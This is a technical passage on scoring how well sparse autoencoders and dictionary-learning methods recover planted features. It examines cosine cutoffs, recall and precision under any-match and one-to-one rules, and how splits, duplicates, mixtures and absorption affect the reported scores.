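In Plascencia's results, the median best cosine ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across groups of SAEs with different training settings, against a cutoff of 0.95. A cosine of 0.47 corresponds to an angle of 62 degrees, with 78% of the latent's squared length outside the feature, and random latents would already have reached 0.34. The SAEs at 0.73 had clearly moved towards the planted features, but almost half the squared length was still outside the feature's direction.

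Averages can be even harder to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues also trained their SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and reported each one's average best cosine. These averages ranged from 0.31 for a Matryoshka SAE (a design that trains nested dictionaries) to 0.83 for a TopK SAE. With a chance level of about 0.13, an average of 0.31 could mean that every feature has a best cosine near 0.31, or that the SAE found a fifth of the features perfectly and did no better than chance on the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires the full list of best cosines, or at least a recovery rate at some cutoff.

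The floor is also easy to underestimate if you consider only one pair at a time. The cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.036 in 768 dimensions. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* uses three standard deviations, or 0.108, as its threshold for a significant cosine, because only about 0.27% of random pairs lie further from zero. That is reasonable for a single comparison chosen in advance, but in a dictionary of 4,096 random latents, about 11 would pass the threshold for each planted feature.

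An experimenter can estimate the chance level without the formulas by scoring random dictionaries. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, does something similar. It matches the latents of SAEs trained from different random starting points and reports their average cosine beside the value for two random dictionaries of the same size. The same approach works for planted features, and it automatically accounts for the matching rule and the treatment of signs.

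### What geometry can settle about the cutoff

The cutoff should be high enough that no pair in the whole cosine table is likely to pass by chance. Replacing M in the floor formula with the number of pairs, N times M, gives a lower limit of 0.59 for Plascencia's set-up, 0.57 for Korznikov and colleagues' and 0.22 for SynthSAEBench. All three are overestimates. For Plascencia's table, the exact formula puts the highest cosine among 65,536 random pairs at only about 0.50.

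The cutoff should also be higher than the cosine between any two planted features, so that a latent that has learned one feature perfectly does not also count as a match for another. Cai and colleagues derive the likely size of the smallest angle among many random directions. For 256 random features in 64 dimensions, the closest pair typically has a cosine just under 0.5, so this limit is no stricter than the one from chance. To exclude equal mixtures of two perpendicular features, the cutoff must be above 0.71.

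Every cutoff from 0.8 to 0.99 therefore satisfies these conditions in all three set-ups, and geometry gives no reason to prefer one over another. The choice depends on how much contamination is acceptable for the latent's intended use.

In steering, a researcher adds a latent's direction to a network's activity to strengthen a concept. If the latent has a cosine of 0.9 with the intended feature, adding 10 units of that feature also adds up to 4.8 units of something else. This may be harmless if the foreign part is spread thinly over many features, but not if it is a single feature with its own effect. Erasing a concept by removing the latent's direction is also incomplete. In a sample that contains only f, it leaves 44% of the feature's length at a cosine of 0.9, and 14% at 0.99.

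For detection, a cutoff can be derived from the range of feature strengths. In Plascencia's generator, an active feature has a strength between 1 and 2. Suppose a researcher detects feature f by taking the dot product of each sample with the latent's direction, and the part of that direction not along f lies along a single perpendicular feature g. At a cosine of 0.9, the weakest sample of f alone scores 0.90 and the strongest sample of g alone scores 0.87, so a threshold can just separate them. At 0.8, the scores are 0.8 and 1.2, and no threshold works. The two scores are equal at a cosine of 0.894. This break-even point would be higher if strengths varied more widely or several features were active at once.

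## How far reported recovery moves with the cutoff

Geometry alone doesn't determine which cutoff to use between about 0.8 and 0.99, and the choice can change the result a great deal. In one group of SAEs that Plascencia trained, 0.5% of the planted features have a match at a cutoff of 0.95, and 9% have one at 0.90. The same change in cutoff would make no difference for other dictionaries, because the effect depends on how many features have a best cosine between the two cutoffs.

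### The cutoffs researchers have used

Early work on dictionary learning used strict cutoffs. Mukherjee and colleagues chose 0.99 in 2014 because, for atoms of length one, it "ensures a near-accurate atom recovery". *Efficient Dictionary Learning via Very Sparse Random Projections* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, Becker and Hughes, 2015) counted every absolute cosine above 0.95 as a success and gave no reason. Its test was easy, with only 15 atoms in 1,000 dimensions, and both algorithms it compared eventually recovered all of them. A different cutoff might not have changed that result, but it could have changed how quickly each algorithm seemed to reach it.

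*Dictionary Learning from Incomplete Data* reports the percentage of planted atoms with a match at each of two cutoffs. It counts atoms matched at 0.99 as recovered, and those matched at 0.90 as potentially recoverable with more training samples or iterations.

The same paper describes a failure that needs a different remedy. Sometimes two learned atoms converge to the same planted atom, and as a result another learned atom becomes an equal mixture of two planted ones. If those two planted atoms are perpendicular, the mixture has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so both fail even the looser test. Replacing learned atoms during training can help here. Together, the two percentages therefore give a rough idea of how many atoms are nearly right and how many need a different remedy.

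Conjecture's 2022 experiments with SAEs averaged the best cosines instead of using a cutoff. Recent SAE papers have used cutoffs again, but different ones. Korznikov and colleagues matched planted features at 0.8. Plascencia used 0.95 because the experiment answers an open problem, MAIS-O43, which defines each outcome and allows the cosine to fall short of 1 by at most 0.05. Plascencia does not argue for that tolerance, and it allows directions to be much further apart than 0.05. Two unit vectors with cosine τ are √(2 − 2τ) apart, which is 0.32 at a cutoff of 0.95 and 0.14 at 0.99.

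Peng and colleagues took the lowest cutoff, 0.7, from Paulo and Belrose. They used it to match the latents of one SAE with those of another on data from language models, where the true features are unknown. Both latents in a match can deviate from the true feature. If two latents each have a cosine of c with the same feature, and their components outside that feature's direction are perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the latents is c². A cosine of 0.7 between them then corresponds to a cosine of 0.84 with the feature, so using 0.7 to match latents with planted features would be a much looser test.

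Theorems about recovery do not settle the question either. Peng and colleagues' theorem for directions holds for every cutoff below 1, but only for features that are common enough, and how common they must be can depend on the cutoff. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* proves that, under its assumptions, every feature's best cosine approaches 1 as the number of features grows, so a dictionary in that limit would pass any fixed cutoff below 1. Experiments have finitely many features, though, and their best cosines are often well below 1.

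### Plascencia's 200 SAEs

The 256 planted features in Plascencia's 64-dimensional data form 128 pairs. In a chosen fraction γ of the pairs, one feature (the child) can fire only when the other (the parent) does. These children are active in 1 of every 1,024 samples, and all other features in 1 of every 32. Raising γ therefore makes more features both rare and dependent on another feature.

The SAEs are the classic type, with a sparsity penalty of strength λ. Plascencia trained each one for 200,000 updates, using all 262,144 training samples in each update. The open problem calls for 165 combinations of γ, λ and dictionary size M. Plascencia ran ten of them in this way, training 20 SAEs from random starting points for each combination, or 200 in total. The table gives the average over the 20 SAEs for each combination.

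| γ | λ | M | Matched one to one at 0.95 | Features reaching 0.90 (of 256) | Median best cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.580 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.589 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.0% | 2.2 | 0.472 |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 256 | 0.1% | 9.6 | 0.512 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 256 | 0.1% | 15.4 | 0.572 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 256 | 0.5% | 23.1 | 0.727 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.584 |
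| 0.8 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.0% | 0.1 | 0.538 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.0% | 0.2 | 0.473 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 512 | 3.6% | 34.3 | 0.712 |

All of these SAEs rebuild the data almost perfectly, but their activations are 10 to 28 times as dense as the planted ones. Plascencia calls this outcome a "diffuse phase" because the SAEs neither recover the dictionary nor merge its features in the way the open problem defines.

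The figures at the start of this section come from the setting with γ = 0.5, λ = 0.003 and M = 256. On average, 0.5% of its features (about one) have a match at 0.95, while 23.1 features, or 9%, reach 0.90. Part of this gap could come from the matching rule rather than the cutoff, because the 0.95 column requires a separate latent for each feature, while the 0.90 column counts a feature if any latent is close enough.

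In a follow-up run, Plascencia trained the same 20 SAEs for another 200,000 updates and counted the features above each cosine cutoff. About 23 per SAE were still above 0.90, and about one was above 0.95. One in 256 is 0.4%, the same share that had a one-to-one match in those SAEs. The one-to-one rule therefore removes almost no features, so the cutoff must cause the gap.

The two rules give the same recall unless some latent matches two planted features. A latent can have a cosine of τ or more with two features only if the cosine between those features is at least 2τ² − 1, which is 0.62 for a cutoff of 0.90. The closest pair of planted features here typically has a cosine just under 0.5, so it is very unlikely that any latent matches two features at 0.90.

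If the rule makes no difference, the ten settings can be pooled at both cutoffs. Across all 200 SAEs, 0.42% of features have a match at a cutoff of 0.95 and about 3.3% have one at 0.90, about eight times as many.

Lowering the cutoff raises recall by very different amounts for different dictionaries, so recall at one cutoff can't be converted into recall at another. At a cutoff of 0.95, doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents with γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.001 raises recall from 0.1% to 3.6%. At 0.90, the same change slightly more than doubles the number of matched features, from 15.4 to 34.3. The larger dictionary does better at both cutoffs, but its relative advantage is much greater at 0.95.

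The cutoff can also change which SAE looks better. At γ = 0.5 and M = 256, the median best cosine is 0.584 for λ = 0.01 and 0.472 for λ = 0.0001, so the typical feature has a closer latent under the stronger penalty. Yet no features reach 0.90 under the stronger penalty, while 2.2 do under the weaker one. For λ = 0.001, the median is 0.572, also lower than for λ = 0.01, but 15.4 features reach 0.90.

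A strict cutoff can leave very few features to count, which makes comparisons unreliable. Plascencia retrained the SAEs at λ = 0.003 with a different method, drawing a random batch of 4,096 samples for each update. The median best cosine rose slightly, from 0.727 to 0.739, but the number of features above 0.95 fell from about one per SAE to about one for every four SAEs. Plascencia concludes that both methods reach the same solution, which seems right given the medians. A reader who saw only recall at 0.95 would think the first method was four times as good.

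The main conclusion still holds at a cutoff of 0.90, where the best of the ten settings recovers only 13% of the features. Plascencia also used the batch method, which was about 64 times faster, to train another 3,300 SAEs across all 165 combinations, and the best setting matched 4.6% of the features at 0.95. These results don't suggest that a slightly lower cutoff would show full recovery.

### A dictionary that passes at 0.95 and fails at 0.99

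Christie, Moscoso and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Atom Refinement*, report a case in which whether a whole dictionary counts as recovered does depend on the cutoff. Their algorithm looks for one planted atom at a time. It starts from a random direction, averages the samples that have the largest dot products with it, and uses that average as the new direction. After a few rounds the direction settles near one atom. Repeating the search from many random starts eventually finds the others.

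In one test, the researchers planted 500 perpendicular atoms and generated 25,000 samples, each combining five of the atoms. They then plotted the cosine between each planted atom and its closest learned direction. All 500 cosines were near 0.965 for their own algorithm and 1.0 for a slower competing algorithm, which they call greedy MOD.

Christie and colleagues describe both results as full recovery without stating a cosine cutoff. Both algorithms would score 100% at a cutoff of 0.95, but at 0.99 the new algorithm would score 0% and greedy MOD would still score 100%.

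A third algorithm is a simpler version of greedy MOD that runs only once, without the extra random starts. It recovers many atoms almost perfectly but misses 5% to 15% of the total, depending on its starting point. At a cutoff of 0.95, the new algorithm scores higher because it finds every atom. If "almost perfectly" means a cosine above 0.99, the simpler version scores much higher at a cutoff of 0.99, even though it misses some atoms entirely.

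The cosine stays below 1 because every sample that contains the target atom also contains other atoms, and averaging does not cancel them completely. In a separate experiment with 300 atoms and three per sample, the cosine levelled off at 0.9876, which would also fail a cutoff of 0.99.

The researchers' proof makes it possible to work out how large this effect can be. Suppose there are N perpendicular atoms with s in each sample, the data contain every possible combination once, and all the selected samples contain the target. Each selected sample then has s − 1 other atoms. The proof shows that no single one of these can appear in more than a fraction s(s − 1)/(N − 1) of the selected samples. If the target's part of the average has length 1, the squared length of everything else is therefore at most

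$$\frac{s(s-1)^2}{N-1}$$

For N = 300 and s = 3, this is 0.040, so the cosine must be at least 0.98. The observed 0.9876 is consistent with that bound. The bound guarantees a cosine of 0.99 only once N reaches about 590. The same procedure could therefore fail a 0.99 cutoff with 300 atoms and pass it with 600, only because the other atoms are spread more thinly.

A near miss of this kind can still be enough to find the atom exactly. Under the assumptions of their proof, Christie and colleagues show that once N is large enough, the samples with the largest dot products are exactly those that contain the target. When the algorithm has sorted the samples this way for every atom, ordinary least squares gives the exact dictionary. A cutoff of 0.95 is therefore more sensible for judging whether the algorithm has identified the atoms. The remaining error matters more to someone who wants to use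 the learned directions as they are, since a cosine of 0.965 leaves about 7% of the squared length outside the atom's direction.

### Recall as a function of the cutoff

Under the any-match rule, recall is the share of features whose best cosine r_i is at or above τ, and both results follow from this definition. As τ increases, recall starts at or near 1 and falls in steps, dropping by 1/N just after each feature's best cosine. Lowering the cutoff from 0.95 to 0.90 therefore raises recall by the share of features whose best cosines are at least 0.90 but below 0.95.

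The choice of cutoff therefore matters most where many best cosines lie close together. Christie and colleagues' algorithm is an extreme case, with reported recovery dropping sharply at a single cutoff near 0.965. In Plascencia's SAEs with λ = 0.003, about 22 of the 256 features have best cosines between 0.90 and 0.95, so lowering the cutoff from 0.95 to 0.90 raises the share that pass from 0.5% to 9%.

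If the best cosines split into a high group and a low group, any cutoff in the gap between them gives the same recall. The failure that *Dictionary Learning from Incomplete Data* describes would produce such a split. Suppose 90% of the planted atoms have a learned atom at a cosine of 0.995, and the rest share learned atoms that are equal mixtures of two planted atoms, with a cosine of 0.71. Recall is then 90% at every cutoff from 0.72 to 0.99, and 100% at 0.70.

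In the example with four planted features and six latents, reported recovery also stays flat over a range of cutoffs. The best cosines for A, B, C and D are 0.97, 0.93, 0.71 and 0.70. Different cutoffs give the following results.

| Cutoff τ | Features matched | Recall | Latents that match | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | A | 1/4 | u₁ | 1/6 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | A, B | 2/4 | u₁, u₂, u₆ | 3/6 | 0.50 |
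| 0.85 | A, B | 2/4 | u₁, u₂, u₃, u₆ | 4/6 | 0.57 |
| 0.70 | A, B, C, D | 4/4 | all except u₅ | 5/6 | 0.91 |

Recall stays at 2/4 for every cutoff above 0.71 and up to 0.93, but precision changes within that range because it depends on the latents' best cosines rather than the planted features'. A small change in the cutoff can therefore alter one score but not the other, so an experimenter who reports both should check both lists of best cosines.

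The jump in recall at a cutoff of 0.70 is misleading. C and D both count as recovered because u₄, which mixes them almost equally, now meets the cutoff for each. Recall is perfect even though the SAE has not separated the two features.

The table also shows why an experimenter cannot choose the cutoff by maximizing F1. The number of guesses stays fixed at six, and the cutoff only decides which of them count as correct. Lowering it can never reduce precision, recall or F1, so the lowest available cutoff always scores at least as high as any other. In most detection problems, by contrast, a stricter threshold means fewer guesses, so precision often rises while recall falls, and F1 can peak at an intermediate threshold.

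In Plascencia's table, the median best cosine is the cutoff at which recall is about 50%, and the count at 0.90 gives recall at a stricter cutoff. For λ = 0.01, recall is 50% at about 0.584 and zero at 0.90. For λ = 0.001, it is 50% at about 0.572 and 6% at 0.90. The two recall curves therefore cross somewhere between 0.584 and 0.90. Nearly all the features have a mediocre match under the stronger penalty, while a small group has much better matches than the rest under the weaker one.

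### What the average best cosine measures

Averaging the best cosines gives every cutoff from 0 to 1 equal weight, so it seems to avoid the need to choose one.

To see why, look at how one feature contributes to the recall curve. Feature A has a best cosine of 0.97, so it counts as recovered at every cutoff from 0 to 0.97. It adds a strip to the area under the curve that is 0.97 wide and 1/4 high. The other features add strips that are 0.93, 0.71 and 0.70 wide. In general, if no best cosine is negative,

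$$\int_0^1 \text{recall}(\tau)\, d\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

In the example, the area is (0.97 + 0.93 + 0.71 + 0.70)/4 = 0.8275. A feature with a negative best cosine would add nothing to the area but lower the average, so the two would no longer be equal. This cannot happen with absolute cosines and is unlikely with signed ones when there are many latents.

Conjecture's score is the area under the recovery curve. Besides their recovery rate at a cutoff of 0.99, Mukherjee and colleagues report the average of one minus each atom's best absolute cosine, which is the area above the curve. Likewise, the area under the precision curve in the example is the average of each latent's best cosine, 0.793.

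The average best cosine does not show how recall changes with the cutoff. A dictionary in which every feature had a best cosine of 0.8275 would have the same average as the example, but its recall at 0.90 would be zero instead of 2/4.

Averaging recovery over all cutoffs from 0 to 1 also gives weight to cutoffs that nobody would use. Half of the range lies below 0.5, where a latent can be more than 60 degrees from the feature. Random latents in Plascencia's set-up already have a median best cosine of about 0.34, so they would account for roughly the first third of the area. Differences between good dictionaries can only show up in the remainder, which makes them look small. Christie and colleagues' algorithm and greedy MOD could score 0% and 100% at a cutoff of 0.99, but their averages are about 0.965 and 1.0.

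Like recall at a single cutoff, the average also takes no account of redundant copies of a feature, as Conjecture pointed out.

### Alternatives to a single cutoff

The simplest improvement is to fix the cutoff before training. Plascencia did this by adopting the open problem's definitions and registering the analysis in advance. This prevents a researcher from trying several cutoffs and reporting the most flattering one, but it doesn't make 0.95 a better choice than 0.90 or help a reader compare the result with a paper that used 0.8.

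Reporting recovery at two cutoffs gives some idea of how quickly it falls as the cutoff rises. *Dictionary Learning from Incomplete Data* uses 0.90 and 0.99, which work well because each value has a meaning and the difference between the two percentages is the share of near misses. The choice of pair still matters. Christie and colleagues' algorithm would score 100% at 0.90 and 0% at 0.99, which shows that all its directions are slightly off. With cutoffs of 0.90 and 0.95, it would score 100% at both and look identical to greedy MOD.

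An average over a limited range of cutoffs is a compromise between a single cutoff and the full average. Object detection provides a well-known precedent. A program's box around an object counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by more than some cutoff, and the COCO benchmark averages its main score over ten overlap cutoffs, from 0.50 to 0.95. The numbers should not be copied directly, because cosines between 0.50 and 0.71 would give credit for equal mixtures of two features. For recall, averaging over all cutoffs from a to 1 gives

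$$\frac{1}{1-a}\int_a^1 \text{recall}(\tau)\, d\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max(0,\; r_i - a)}{1-a}$$

Each feature's score is zero up to a cosine of a, then rises linearly to 1 at a cosine of 1. With a = 0.8, features A and B in the example score 0.85 and 0.65, C and D score zero, and the average is 0.375. The dictionary in which every best cosine is 0.8275 has the same full average as the example but scores only 0.14 on this measure. Christie and colleagues' algorithm scores about 0.83 and greedy MOD scores 1.0, which is a more reasonable difference than either a tie or 0% against 100%.

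The range is still a choice, however, and the score is harder to interpret than a share of features. A score of 0.375 could mean that three eighths of the features have a best cosine of 1 and the rest have best cosines below the range, or that every feature has a best cosine of 0.875.

The full recall curve avoids these ambiguities because it contains the recall at every cutoff, the median and all the averages above. Christie and colleagues come close to publishing one when they plot the best cosine of each of their 500 atoms, and Plascencia does the same for one of the ten settings with a histogram. A list of each planted feature's best cosine, which is 16,384 numbers for SynthSAEBench, lets readers recompute recall at any cutoff. A second list, of each latent's best cosine, does the same for precision under the any-match rule. These lists are not enough to compute a one-to-one score, which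 also depends on which latents are close to which features.

Single numbers are more convenient than curves when a paper compares dozens of SAEs. The paper can report recall at a cutoff fixed in advance as its main result, add recall at a second cutoff, and put the lists in an appendix or data file. The curves then show how much a ranking depends on the cutoff. If one SAE's curve is above another's at every cutoff from 0.8 to 0.99, it has better recall throughout that range. If the curves cross, the paper should give the range of cutoffs over which it claims that one SAE recovers more features.

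## Crediting split, duplicated and merged features

Several latents can lie close to one planted feature, and one latent can lie close to several features. In the example with four features (A to D) and six latents (u₁ to u₆), u₁ and u₂ have cosines of 0.97 and 0.92 with A. At a cutoff of 0.9, the any-match rule counts both as correct. A one-to-one rule matches A to only one latent, so the other counts as a false positive.

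To score a dictionary one to one, an experimenter lists the pairs at or above the cutoff and finds the largest set in which no feature and no latent appears twice. If that set has K pairs, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{K}{N}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{K}{M}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2K}{N+M}$$

At a cutoff of 0.9, the example has three pairs: A with u₁, A with u₂, and B with u₆. Only one of A's two pairs can count, so K = 2. At 0.70, u₄ reaches the cutoff for both C and D but can be matched to only one of them, so K = 3.

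| Cutoff | Rule | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Any-match | 2/4 | 3/6 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | One-to-one | 2/4 | 2/6 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | Any-match | 4/4 | 5/6 | 0.91 |
| 0.70 | One-to-one | 3/4 | 3/6 | 0.60 |

Greedy matching, which always takes the highest remaining cosine, can miss the largest set of matches. Suppose latent 1 has a cosine of 0.71 with feature P and 0.70 with feature Q, while latent 2 has a cosine of 0.70 with P and zero with Q. At a cutoff of 0.70, greedy matching pairs P with latent 1 and leaves Q unmatched. Pairing P with latent 2 and Q with latent 1 gives two matches. Plascencia used an exact matching algorithm to avoid this problem and tested it on cases designed to make greedy matching fail.

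### When the two rules can disagree

At a cutoff of τ, a latent matches a feature if the angle between them is at most θ, where cos θ = τ. If one latent matches two features, the angle between those features is at most 2θ, because the direct route from one to the other is never longer than the route through the latent. The double-angle formula turns this into a condition on the features' own cosine:

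$$\cos(f, g) \ge \cos 2\theta = 2\tau^2 - 1$$

The same argument applies to two latents that match one feature. Their cosine with each other must also be at least 2τ² − 1.

| Cutoff τ | Largest angle between the pair | Smallest cosine between the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 91° | −0.02 |
| 0.8 | 74° | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 52° | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 36° | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 16° | 0.96 |

If no two planted features are this close, each latent matches at most one feature. Matched features therefore never share a latent, so both rules give the same recall. Precision can still differ, because several latents can match the same feature.

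The planted features are known, so an experimenter can calculate before training which cutoffs could make the rules give different recall. If the closest two features have a cosine of s, this can happen only at cutoffs up to √((1 + s)/2). For Plascencia's features, s is just under 0.5, so the limit is about 0.87. For SynthSAEBench, the closest pair of random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.2, so the limit is near 0.78.

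Korznikov and colleagues counted a feature as recovered if any latent had a cosine of at least 0.8 with it. Under this rule, one latent can match two features if the cosine between the features is at least 0.28. Their experiment had 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, so a typical feature has about seven neighbours that close. Some of the reported matches could therefore come from a latent that lies between two features. A one-to-one score, which matches each latent to at most one feature, would show whether any did.

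Schnass (2018), in *Dictionary learning*, gives a different condition, which applies after training. Schnass measures the distance between two dictionaries by their worst-matched atom. This distance is the same whether each planted atom is matched to its nearest learned atom or must have a separate partner, if every cosine between partners is higher than every cosine between non-partners.

### Scores for simple cases

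Dictionaries don't always have exactly one latent per feature. Two latents may be near-copies of each other, or each may represent a narrower variant of the same feature. One latent may mix two features. In absorption, the latent for a child feature also takes over some of the representation of its parent feature. The table scores simple versions of these cases, with perpendicular features. Each cell gives recall, then precision.

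| Case | Any-match, 0.9 | One-to-one, 0.9 | Any-match, 0.7 | One-to-one, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, two exact copies | 1/1, 2/2 | 1/1, 1/2 | 1/1, 2/2 | 1/1, 1/2 |
| One feature, a latent 20° to each side | 1/1, 2/2 | 1/1, 1/2 | 1/1, 2/2 | 1/1, 1/2 |
| One feature, a latent 30° to each side | 0/1, 0/2 | 0/1, 0/2 | 1/1, 2/2 | 1/1, 1/2 |
| Two features, one equal mixture | 0/2, 0/1 | 0/2, 0/1 | 2/2, 1/1 | 1/2, 1/1 |
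| Parent and child, one latent on the parent and one on their sum | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/2, 2/2 | 2/2, 2/2 |

The rule matters most for copies. For absorption it makes no difference at either cutoff.

### Copies

Dictionaries that contain duplicate features often miss others, a failure that *Dictionary Learning from Incomplete Data* describes. Schnass planted 48 atoms in 32 dimensions, combined two of them in each sample, and ran a dictionary learning algorithm from ten random starting points. Four runs missed two atoms and six missed four. For each missing pair, the learned dictionary contained a second copy of an atom it had already found and an equal mixture of the two missing atoms.

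A run that found 46 atoms therefore has 47 latents that match them and one mixture. If the found atoms are recovered almost exactly, the any-match rule gives a recall of 46/48 and a precision of 47/48 at a cutoff of 0.9, while the one-to-one rule gives 46/48 for both. At a cutoff of 0.7, the mixture counts as a match for both missing atoms (ignoring signs, as Schnass does), so the any-match rule gives perfect recall and precision even though the dictionary lacks two atoms. The one-to-one rule gives 47/48 for both.

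Schnass also sketches a proof that such a dictionary is a stable fixed point of the algorithm, so further iterations would not separate the mixture. In the synthetic experiments, replacing one of the two copies with a carefully chosen new direction led to full recovery. Knowing the number of copies is therefore useful in itself, because each extra copy takes up a place that a missing feature could fill.

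Penalizing similar latents during training, an obvious remedy for duplicates, can also create them. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, added a penalty on the absolute cosines between latents in a two-dimensional test. In some runs, two latents ended up pointing the same way. To reach a more useful position, one of them would have had to pass through an angle of 45 or 135 degrees with each of the other three. Its absolute cosines add up to 2.12 there, but only to 1 when it points the same way as its copy, so the penalty kept the copies together.

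### Narrower variants

A split feature can fail the cutoff even when the average of its latents points exactly along it. For example, if two latents lie 30 degrees from the feature on opposite sides, each has a cosine of 0.87 with it, so both fail a cutoff of 0.9. At 20 degrees, the cosine is 0.94 and both pass.

Splits into more than two variants have a similar geometry. Suppose a parent feature p has five children, with all six directions perpendicular to each other, and each of five latents points along the sum of the parent and a different child. Each latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both the parent and its own child, and 0.5 with each of the other latents. At a cutoff of 0.9, the dictionary has recovered none of the six features. At 0.7, all six count as recovered under the any-match rule and five under the one-to-one rule. Yet the average of the five latents has a cosine of 0.91 with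 the parent.

Splits found in real networks have similar cosines. *Beyond SAEs* proposes ConSDL, a dictionary learner that computes latent activations separately for each input instead of using an encoder. On the activity of CLIP, an image model, an ordinary SAE learned one latent for beer bottles. ConSDL learned five latents for things like bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Their cosines were above 0.7 with the SAE's latent and around 0.5 with one another. A "golden retriever" latent in a small ConSDL dictionary had six counterparts in a larger one, for features such as fur, tails and puppies. Their cosines were between 0.65 and 0.75 with the original latent and again around 0.5 with one another.

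These values are close to what we would expect if each latent were an equal sum of a shared parent and its own child. That doesn't prove that they are, but it suggests caution before calling each latent a separate feature. In planted data, an experimenter could check by measuring each latent's cosine with both the parent and the children.

### Mixtures

An equal mixture of two perpendicular features has a cosine of about 0.71 with each, so it only just passes a cutoff of 0.7 for both. If the features have a cosine of s with each other, the mixture has a cosine of √((1 + s)/2) with each, and it passes only if s is at least −0.02. In Plascencia's 64-dimensional data, about 56% of random feature pairs meet that condition. Two SAEs with the same number of mixtures could therefore get different recall at 0.7 depending on which features they mixed.

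A one-to-one rule usually limits the credit for mixtures, but it can fail completely. Anders and colleagues built data from two sets of two features, and every sample contained one feature from each set. A small network stored each set as a pair of opposite directions, so the four features pointed right, left, up and down. When the amounts of the two features in a sample varied independently, almost all the SAEs trained on the network's activity learned the four diagonals, each combining one feature from each set.

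Each diagonal has a cosine of 0.71 with two features, and each feature is equally close to two diagonals. At a cutoff of 0.7, one-to-one matching can therefore pair every feature with its own latent, so recall and precision are both 4/4. At 0.9, both are zero. In another test, where 75% of the samples contained only one feature, more SAEs found the true features, but many still learned diagonals.

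Mixtures can also arise because the dictionary is too small. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE with fewer latents than there are true features merges parts of correlated features. They call this "feature hedging" and attribute it to the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty. These mixtures can be unequal, and one that is mostly a single feature can still match that feature at a cosine cutoff of 0.9 under either rule.

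### Absorption

When a child feature fires only if its parent does, a latent that represents both lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the two features are perpendicular and each has magnitude 1 when present. A sample with both needs 2 units of activation with separate latents, but only 1.41 with a latent along the joint direction. A sample with the parent alone needs 1 unit either way. If the child ever appeared alone, the joint latent would worsen the reconstruction by adding some of the parent's direction, which no nonnegative activation could remove.

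Plascencia describes a proof that, for two nested features, the best dictionary has one latent on the parent and one on the normalized sum of parent and child. An SAE learned the same two directions in the absorption experiment by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues. At a cosine cutoff of 0.9, only the parent counts as recovered. At 0.7, the latent on the sum also matches the child, so recall and precision are both perfect, even under the one-to-one rule.

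Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, concludes more generally from the same kind of objective that an optimal dictionary can contain a pair of features only if each still varies enough while the other is off. If "labrador" is always zero when "dog" is off, the pair is unstable at every angle unless the two directions are identical. Splitting "dog" into one latent per breed avoids this by making the latents mutually exclusive. Absorption does the same, with one latent for labradors and another for all other dogs. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one category is "none of the others".

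It is less clear how closely trained SAEs follow this theory. Dorrell checked about 3,700 active latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no pair that broke the condition. But Plascencia's SAEs did not reach the predicted optimum for nested pairs, even when every feature belonged to such a pair. Plascencia lists several possible reasons, including the encoder's limitations and the much larger number of features.

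A child can also dominate the joint direction. If the child's amount is usually three times the parent's, the joint latent has a cosine of 0.95 with the child and matches it at a cutoff of 0.9. Peng and colleagues found such uneven combinations in SAEs trained on text embeddings, using the directions in their largest SAE as stand-ins for the true features. In an SAE with 2,048 latents, one latent was roughly 0.85 times the direction for words beginning with "ab" plus 0.36 times the direction for words beginning with "a". It would match the "ab" feature at a cutoff of 0.7 but neither feature at 0.9.

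The parent's latent in that SAE would pass a cutoff of 0.9 because its direction contained 0.92 of the "a" direction, but the latent fired on only 24% of the "ab" words.

When features are nested, the direction of the child's latent is also not fully determined. Peng and colleagues show that subtracting part of the parent's direction from the child's latent, and raising the parent's activation to compensate, lowers the child's cosine with its planted feature without changing the reconstruction or the inputs on which each latent fires.

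### The MAIS-O43 definitions

The open problem that Plascencia worked on, MAIS-O43, defines splits and merges separately instead of leaving them to the matching rule. It belongs to a collection of open problems that Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, introduces to mathematicians. As Plascencia states them, the definitions are:

- Recovery: every planted feature can have its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95.
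- Split: at least two live latents have a cosine of 0.95 or more with the same feature.
- Merge: a live latent lies within a distance of 0.05 of some positive combination of two features, but has a cosine of at most 0.9 with each of them.

A latent is live if its activation exceeds 10⁻⁸ on at least one evaluation sample. In symbols, a latent u of length one merges features f_i and f_k if there are numbers α and β, both at least 0.1, such that

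$$\|u - \alpha f_i - \beta f_k\| \le 0.05, \qquad \cos(u, f_i) \le 0.9, \qquad \cos(u, f_k) \le 0.9$$

These definitions leave a gap between cosines of 0.90 and 0.95. For example, a latent equal to 0.92f + 0.39g, where f and g are perpendicular planted features, combines only those two features, but its cosine with f is too low for a match and too high for a merge. In the six-latent example, u₂ falls into the same gap because its cosine with A is 0.92.

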